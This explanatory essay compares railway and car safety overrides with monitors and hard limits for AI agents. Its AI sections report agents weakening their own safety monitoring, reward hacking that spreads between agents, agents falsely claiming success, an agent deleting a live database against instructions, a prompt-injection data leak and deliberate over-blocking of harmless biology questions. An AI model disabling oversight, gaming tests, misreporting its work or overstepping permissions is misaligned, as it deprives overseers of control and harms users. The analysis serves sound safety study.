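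The most recent large study of results on the road is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government. It linked the factory equipment of 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. To allow for differences in how much people drive, the researchers compared crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead with control crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) could not affect. If cars without AEB had 100 rear-end crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it had 50, the estimated reduction in rear-end crashes would be 50%.

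| Crashes | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all severities | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Same, with fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, with any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |

The last row is for systems that can also detect pedestrians. The figure may be low partly because people step out when h is already negative, and partly because they are hard to detect in the dark. The reduction in rear-end crashes was 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023, up from 45.5% for 2015 to 2017.

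The PARTS data showed which cars had AEB but not whether it was switched on, so AEB that is on may prevent more crashes than these figures suggest. But every car with AEB also had a collision warning, so the study can't separate the crashes that the override prevented from those that drivers prevented by braking when they heard the warning.

False braking is more dangerous in a car than on a TGV. An unnecessary TVM stop delays the train, but the track circuits protect it from trains behind. A car that brakes hard on an open road for a shadow or an overhead sign may be hit by the car behind. CarExpert mentions reports of such "phantom" braking in some models. Designers can reduce it by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle, but the computer then brakes later for real ones.

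### How much braking the law should require

Nearly all new cars in the United States already have automatic emergency braking (AEB) because of a voluntary agreement from 2016. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports that twenty manufacturers have now met the agreement's final goal. The agreed standard is low. A car passes if it can slow by 16 km/h in one of two tests, run at 19 and 40 km/h, or by 8 km/h in both.

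The federal rule that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, issued in May 2024 requires far more. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, detect pedestrians by day and night, and apply the brakes at up to 145 km/h when a collision is imminent. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' association said the rule would endlessly frustrate drivers, and went to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025.

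On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

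Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in a statement reproduced in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group said the decision was hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The objection has some force, but a driverless taxi can carry sensors that would be too expensive for an ordinary car. NHTSA's test results support the carmakers' claim that the high-speed requirement is difficult to meet. They are a weaker reason to delay the low-speed requirements, because the computer can wait longer before braking at low speeds.

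### When the driver stops responding

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reacts to obstacles, so it won't stop the car if the driver faints on an empty road. The nearest equivalent of the vigilance device (VACMA) is a system that stops the car when the driver no longer responds. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, sounds a warning and jerks the brakes to rouse the driver if it detects no steering, braking or acceleration. It then switches on the hazard lights and stops the car. Newer versions can steer the car to the side of the road if the other lanes are clear. Some manufacturers use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head.

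VACMA only has to brake, because the rails steer the train. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on each side. If it drifts by 1° at 100 km/h, it crosses the line in under 2 seconds, well before VACMA would have braked for a driver who let go. An automatic override in a car therefore depends on lane-keeping, and may not work where the markings are worn or the bend is too tight.

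International vehicle regulations generally limit the planned deceleration in these stops to 4 m/s², about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. From 100 km/h, such a stop takes 7 seconds and 96 m. Gentle braking gives the drivers behind time to react and the car's own driver time to take over if the system has made a mistake.

Some coaches in Japan have an emergency stop button that the driver or a passenger can press. If a passenger presses it, the coach waits a few seconds so that a healthy driver can cancel the stop. People in the front seats can recognise a collapsed driver much more reliably than a steering sensor can, but they must be awake and know about the button to use it.

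PARTS did not study systems that stop a car when its driver is unresponsive, and their benefit is harder to measure than AEB's because drivers seldom collapse at the wheel. The stopped car may also be standing in a live lane. VACMA's alarm alerts a control centre that can stop other trains, but with a car's hazard lights and automatic emergency call, each approaching driver still has to notice the car.

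### Waymo and the closed freeway

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it must reach a safe state by itself. On 5 November 2026, three cars operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, though the order did not require it to.

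Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the regulator called them an imminent hazard. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports the regulator's reasons. Closures contain workers and equipment, and the cars had kept entering them after similar incidents in May, an earlier restriction and attempts to correct the problem.

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles (430 million km) to the end of June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by IIHS researchers, judged from incident reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% below that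 of human drivers in the same areas. The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

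The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025 and interrupted them in May 2026, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so they would kill about three over the distance Waymo had covered, too few for a firm comparison of deaths. The software also keeps changing, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua. An average over all crashes is a poor measure of a rare danger such as a construction closure, where a single mistake could kill several workers.

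A railway closes a track by transmitting a stop code, but road workers close a lane with cones and signs, in a layout that may be new that night and missing from any map. In the police incident, the car presumably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get around them, but it failed to recognise that together they meant "stay behind". An override that checks for obstacles would not have helped, because the lane beside them may well have been empty.

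A driverless car can usually stop safely on a quiet street whenever it is unsure, but on a freeway it could be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 105 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 115 m to stop, and may not realise that the car ahead is stationary until they are closer than that. A car has much less control over what happens behind it than in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

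Stopping can cause trouble even on city streets. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out and added to the congestion. Pulling over can do more harm. In October 2023, in the same city, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision, and the car started to pull over, as it would after a minor one, dragging her about 6 m.

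The right response to a closure depends on when the car recognises it. At 105 km/h, a car that recognises the closure from 300 m away has about 10 seconds to change lanes. If it recognises the closure only at the cones, it can only stop in live traffic or drive in among the workers.

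## What could an override of an AI system detect?

TVM is a simple machine that supervises a fallible driver. With an AI system, the fallible controller is a machine far more complicated than any that supervises a train. Its supervisor is either a person, who may be too slow, or another learned model, which may also be wrong.

The controller is typically a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and writes its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model connected to tools that also let it run commands, change files or send messages.

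Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user's permission before each risky action. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to the security company Backslash Security. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports a study in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the requests. The 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of them, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. The testers probably had less to lose than developers working on their own files, but they let through 86% of the dangerous commands, which is close to the 93% of all requests that ordinary users approve. Like British drivers cancelling the AWS horn, they seem to have been responding mostly out of habit.

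In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the permission requests with the classifier for most individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The agent now works nine times longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. People therefore see much less of what it does, so more depends on what the classifier can detect.

A monitor can examine the model's answers, the actions an agent proposes, the reasoning many models write out before answering or acting, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token.

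### Answers

The usual monitor for answers is a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's engineers write rules for what it should block and allow, generate example conversations from the rules, and train the classifier on them. They then choose a threshold for blocking. A common method is to decide what share of ordinary conversations the classifier may block, such as one in 1,000, and measure how much harmful text still gets through.

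*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that needs less computing and judges each answer together with the question. It checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. A first stage that uses very little computing examines everything and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a more accurate second stage.

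In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Some of these were presumably harmful, so the false-alarm rate was probably lower. Comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% exaggerates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computing was larger, at more than 96%.

Testers found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours of work. That is a good result, but it does not give a failure rate in the railway sense. A track circuit can fail because of rust on the rails, but people deliberately search for gaps in a classifier, so past attempts are a poor guide to the next one.

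### Actions

An action can be easier to judge than an answer because the monitor can check exactly what the agent is about to do. The action can also wait for that check, since a command has no effect until it runs, whereas a train keeps moving while its computer calculates whether to brake.

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents did more than the user intended. One deleted branches of shared code after misinterpreting an instruction, and another attempted to change a live database. Claude Code's classifier is meant to stop such actions. A fast first stage flags suspicious ones and a second stage re-examines them. gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's results:

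| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage rightly flagged. TVM's designers faced the same choice between safety and punctuality with their two processing chains.

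The 17% represents about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which the classifier did much worse. The researchers deliberately placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not allowed to change. The classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones. BestHub points out that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real incidents that were often less ambiguous.

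The classifier's detection rate is 89%, 83%, 94% or 19%, depending on the test. Differences between versions of the classifier may explain some of the spread, but the difficulty of the cases probably matters more. A speed sensor's reliability doesn't vary in this way, since it measures 171 km/h as easily as 250 km/h.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second model can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. How much the check reveals depends on whether the text mentions what actually influenced the answer.

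*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested this by giving models misleading hints. A monitor that saw only the final answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases where the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and more than 90% for two of the models. The answer alone mentioned the hint in only 0.5% of cases. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither text mentioned it, so even a monitor that read both perfectly would have missed them.

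*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes the claim that a model has to reveal what it is doing when it cannot do a task without written reasoning. That claim offers hope for monitoring if the most dangerous tasks are hard enough to require such reasoning. In the paper's tests, two small models sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they reasoned in writing, yet monitoring of those cases was still imperfect. The failures therefore cannot all have come from models inventing a justification for an answer they would have given anyway.

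*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that a model's biased or self-justifying reasoning can also mislead the monitor that reads it, even when the model isn't trying to deceive. The paper treats the monitor's detection rate as the result that matters, because a model can score well on every leading measure of reasoning quality while harmful behaviour goes undetected.

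### Activations

A railway cannot observe a driver's thoughts, but engineers can record every internal number in a language model, even though they do not know what most of them mean.

A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether something is wrong. If the activations at one token are a₁, a₂ and so on, the probe calculates

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. A positive z means that harm is more likely than not. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to a tool for finding out what information a model's internal states contain. Later researchers turned it into a monitor that can often detect trouble earlier and with less computation than a classifier that works from the text.

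Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score, z, over 16 tokens during training so that one odd value does not halt an answer. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25 and the answer continues. If all 16 score 1, the average is 1 and the probe flags the answer.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to decide at every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The shared paragraph then has very little effect on training, while a confident false alarm, which would cut off a harmless answer, is heavily penalised.

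In Cunningham and colleagues' example, the probe needs only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations, their best probe missed about 1.4% of a collection of earlier attempts to obtain dangerous information. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than separate classifiers did.

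Engineers may be able to detect a problem this way without being able to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to look for signs that a model was about to state something false. In larger models, the signal was present before the first word of the answer. Shifting the activations away from the pattern associated with false answers corrected none of those answers in any of the seven models tested. Simply measuring the model's confidence in its own words identified false answers better than the probes did in every model above a fairly small size, but this was possible only after the model had produced the words. An override based on a probe can therefore stop an answer early, much as COVIT can brake a train, but it cannot yet correct the answer.

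### One harmful action in 100,000

Suppose agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, rates close to those of Anthropic's best probe, would catch 99 harmful actions a day and stop about 10,000 harmless ones.

The share of alarms that are genuine is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here the result is just under 1%. For half the alarms to be genuine, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundred times lower.

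The next table applies some of the measured rates to the same 10 million actions. The last row assumes that all the traffic is as ambiguous as the stress test, although ordinary work is less ambiguous.

| Monitor | Harmful actions missed per day | Harmless actions stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| Example: 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 1 | 10,000 |
| Claude Code, both stages, real cases | 17 | 40,000 |
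| Claude Code, first stage alone, real cases | 7 | 850,000 |
| Claude Code in the stress test | 81 | 2 million |

People could review the alarms instead of letting the monitor block everything it flags. At two minutes each, the 10,099 alarms in the example would occupy 42 people for an eight-hour day. If the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop only about 13 of the 99 harmful actions the monitor flagged.

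Extra alarms can also make reviewers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less likely to catch a dangerous action as the workload grows. In a model like this, a monitor that flags more actions can let more harm through because it tires the reviewer. The simulation draws on a known effect but does not measure real reviewers. On the Washington metro, dangerous faults did get lost among harmless ones.

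Railways avoid the base-rate problem partly because the event they detect, a train occupying a block, is common. If the 240 daily trains on the Paris–Lyon line are split evenly between the two directions, and each takes 33 seconds to pass through a 2,100 m block at 270 km/h, the block is occupied for about 5% of the day. Most "occupied" readings are therefore correct. In the AI example, only 0.001% of actions are harmful.

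A false "occupied" reading also does little harm, since it only delays a train, but such readings have to be rare. The 240 trains enter about 48,000 blocks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per block would cause 48 needless stops a day. EPSF's target for the on-board equipment is at most about one significant incident every two weeks over the same distance.

The consequences of stopping an AI system vary much more than those of stopping a train. Blocking a command may waste a few seconds, but halting an agent halfway through changing a database could leave the data unusable.

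### A weaker model as the fallback

False alarms do less harm when the user gets something other than a refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model skilled enough at hacking and biology to help people do serious damage. When its classifiers flag a request in one of these fields, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

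Opus 4.8 serves as a fallback, much like the fallback controller in Simplex. Engineers can show which states a Simplex fallback can recover from, but Opus 4.8 is another large language model, and nobody has proved what it will or won't do. It is the safer choice because it has less knowledge that could cause a disaster, so a mistake should do less harm.

A false alarm only gives the user a somewhat weaker answer, so Anthropic could set a very cautious threshold. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

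In June, the user seconds0 ran a small test that put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, which blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology at launch.

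By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced switches on biology questions by about 85%. The fallback by then was a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic found that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but it didn't publish a miss rate. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin.

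### Harm that depends on context

An override needs to measure the danger, and for AI systems this is the hardest of the six conditions to meet. A track circuit detects metal across the rails, which is the danger itself or very close to it. A classifier can detect only words and commands, and how harmful those are depends on who is using them and why.

To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. Anthropic also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either kind of work could look much like a request from someone planning to hurt people. The difference may not be in the text at all, in which case even a better classifier could not detect it.

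The same is true of actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* collects 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and classes 54 as ambiguous. One example is a command that discards a programmer's changes before they have been copied anywhere else. This is right if the programmer wanted to start again, but otherwise it destroys a day's work.

Even with perfect information, somebody would have to choose a threshold. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful action through and S the cost of a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when pH exceeds (1 − p)S. This gives a threshold of

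p = S / (S + H)

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the stop, the monitor should intervene once the probability of harm reaches about 0.1%. Someone who judges the harm to be only 100 times as bad would wait until 1%, so two people could agree on every fact about the action and still disagree about whether to stop it.

This kind of disagreement led to the suspension of Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a reported gap in its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company's own tests showed that weaker models could do what the report described, so Anthropic concluded that the gap had exposed nothing especially dangerous. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. Access returned on 1 July.

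Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious such a gap is. With other companies, it has proposed scoring each gap by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many different tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria might shorten arguments, but people still have to assign the scores. The plans at La Milesse showed the right speed limit, whereas no comparable document sets out how much virology a model should explain.

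### A monitor with the same blind spots

A learned monitor may resemble the model it supervises much more than TVM's speed supervision resembles a driver, particularly if the same company trained both models on similar data.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection of software, but concedes that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer may overlook the kinds of security flaw that the writer tends to introduce. The reviewer may also silently approve a change when an unsure human would normally mention the doubt. The paper recommends using several reviewers based on different models. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, both will miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 5% if the second also misses half of what the first misses.

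*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) illustrates how badly a capable model can judge another. The study looked at agents that claim success when they have failed, and compared language models acting as judges with a much simpler detector that feeds word counts into decision trees. When each method could flag 10% of the agents' sessions, the simple detector found 72% of the false claims, though half of its flags were false alarms. The best judge found 13%, barely more than the 10% expected from flagging sessions at random. The judges tended to rate a session as more complete if the agent used confident language, whatever the outcome.

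It is therefore worth combining different kinds of monitor, just as cars combine different kinds of sensor. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier together outperformed either alone. However, the probe depends on the model's own activations, and the researchers trained it with labels from another classifier, so the two are not fully independent.

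The theory of overrides also assumes that the controller cannot change the monitor. But in October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A monitor that judges what an agent means to do cannot by itself prevent this, so developers also need to limit what the agent has permission to change.

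### Cheating that spreads between agents

When a train on a TVM line has a problem, the trains behind it slow down. AI agents that share their work can pass on problems in a more harmful way.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway had cheated.

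When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's programs, in which software marked each program as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated, apparently because of one sentence in the team instructions stating that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

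The faulty test had the same role as the wrong speed limit at La Milesse. The software compared each program with the test, found that the two agreed and marked the program as accepted, which was a wrong-side failure for the other agents.

Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. This was probably because the record showed them working code for a test that honest programs could not pass. A track circuit signals to the next train only that the block is occupied, so the next driver cannot copy what the driver ahead did wrong.

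Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the programs of six neighbours, but no marks of approval. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat did carry the habit over to a new problem within a single conversation. On that problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

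The results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The figures therefore measure how easily cheating spreads once it has started, not how often it starts in ordinary use.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In teams with one cheater and no marks of approval, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore suggests running hidden tests and making sure that warnings reach the team before any program is accepted. No one has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would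 stop others from copying it.

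## Can AI systems be given limits as measurable as a train's?

TVM's on-board computer only has to compare two speeds, whereas a classifier has to estimate harm. Developers can give an AI agent similarly measurable limits by routing its actions through a simple program. The program checks an amount, an address or a count against a preset limit, regardless of what the agent intends.

### Limits that a simple program can check

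| Limit | What the program checks | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether the agent's account may change this file or database | Changes outside the permitted area | Damage inside it |
| Spending | The total so far plus the next payment | Losses above the cap | Bad purchases below it |
| Rate of action | The number of actions in the last minute | A runaway loop | A single harmful action |
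| Network access | The address the agent wants to reach | Contact with unlisted sites | Data sent through a listed one |
| Approval | Whether a person has confirmed an irreversible step | Steps nobody has confirmed | Steps somebody confirms without reading |

A permission limits an agent only if software enforces it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. His instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and the agent's account could still delete the database. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. An agent confined to a test database can still ruin that database, but it cannot reach the live records.

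OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025 with no internet access during tasks. That October, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. The operating system confines the agent to chosen folders, and a separate program checks every address the agent tries to reach. In Anthropic's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. With fewer requests to answer, people may read them more carefully.

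The same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a gap in a similar list of permitted addresses. Instructions hidden in a document could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's account with Anthropic. Anthropic's own address was on the list, and the filter did not check whose account would receive the data.

In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol for purchases made by AI agents. A user signs a digital mandate stating what an agent may buy and at what price, and the companies handling the payment can check the signature. An agent with a mandate for a coat under $200 cannot spend $2,000, but it can still buy a coat the user doesn't want.

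Rate limits matter because people need time to notice a mistake. If an agent can make r payments a minute of at most c each, and somebody stops it after T minutes, the loss is at most

L = rcT

The amount an AI agent can lose before someone stops it corresponds to vτ, the distance a train covers before its brakes take hold. With ten payments a minute of up to $50 each, the loss could reach $22,500 in 45 minutes. A $2,000 cap on total payments would limit the loss to that amount even if nobody was watching. But the cap has to cover all the agents together, since a hundred agents with $2,000 each could lose $200,000.

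Human approval is the least mechanical of these limits. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to ask before purchases and other actions with real consequences, so the model has to recognise when to ask. A payment system that rejects any purchase without a person's signature does not depend on the model's judgement. In both cases, the person may approve out of habit, as users of Claude Code seem to have done.

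These limits meet the conditions for an override that are hardest to meet with learned monitors, because a program can measure the quantity exactly and somebody can set the threshold in advance. However, the size of a payment is a much weaker guide to the harm it does than a train's speed is to its stopping distance. The agent's account must also have no permission to change the limits. OpenAI's agents were able to weaken the company's monitoring during routine tasks, and a spending cap would be just as vulnerable if an agent could edit it.

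### A $2 million limit with no brake

Automated trading offers evidence about numerical limits on fast software. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a program, unused since 2003, that broke a customer's order into smaller ones. A counter was supposed to stop the program once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting the program. The new software reused the signal that had once switched the program on, so when customers' orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old program and sent smaller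 orders without stopping.

The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Many of these trades went into an account with a limit of $2 million. If the combined position of $6.65 billion had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Staff watched the positions on a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

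A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault without any understanding of the stock market. In 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a pre-set capital limit. Knight had such a limit, but nothing that automatically stopped its orders when they exceeded it.

### Halting a whole market

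Stock exchanges also stop trading for everyone when prices fall too far. American exchanges introduced these circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Under the current rules, a computer checks every second how far the S&P 500 index has fallen from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

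The exchanges took several attempts to reach these figures. They first set the thresholds in points, which became smaller percentages as the index rose. In October 1997, a fall of 350 points stopped the market. That was only 4.5%, a drop that had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. On 6 May 2010, the market dropped about 9% in minutes and recovered without reaching that threshold, although some shares traded at one cent. The exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7% and added separate limits for single stocks.

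A spending cap for AI agents could become outdated in the same way. A limit that suits an agent making ten purchases a day may be far too low, or too high, when its work changes.

In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the 7% threshold stopped the market four times in eight trading days. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, gives the details:

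| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes after the halt ended. The futures exchange in Chicago, which had to stop trading by hand after a telephone call, took about a minute longer, during which about 4,400 contracts were traded there.

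### Do halts calm selling or hasten it?

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so some of the calming would probably have happened without them.

Critics suspect that halts also have a magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model that predicts this behaviour and tested it on trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, trading increased and volatility rose at an accelerating rate. Bad news might produce some of the same pattern without a circuit breaker, since it makes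 prices both fall and fluctuate.

WFE, the exchanges' industry association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts in March 2020, the opposite of a magnet effect. The working group found no magnet effect either. It pointed out that prices kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds, but this is weak evidence because a magnet effect would appear before a halt. On 16 March it could have appeared only during one second of trading. The market approached the threshold slowly only on 18 March, over about two hours, and one day is not enough to settle the question.

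China's experience supports the critics. Its circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016 with a 5% threshold, stopped the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed price adjustments and increased volatility. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports Chen's advice to set wider thresholds in markets that normally fluctuate more, and to look for direct signs that trading has broken down. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly calculates that a halt based on volatility instead of price would reduce the magnet effect.

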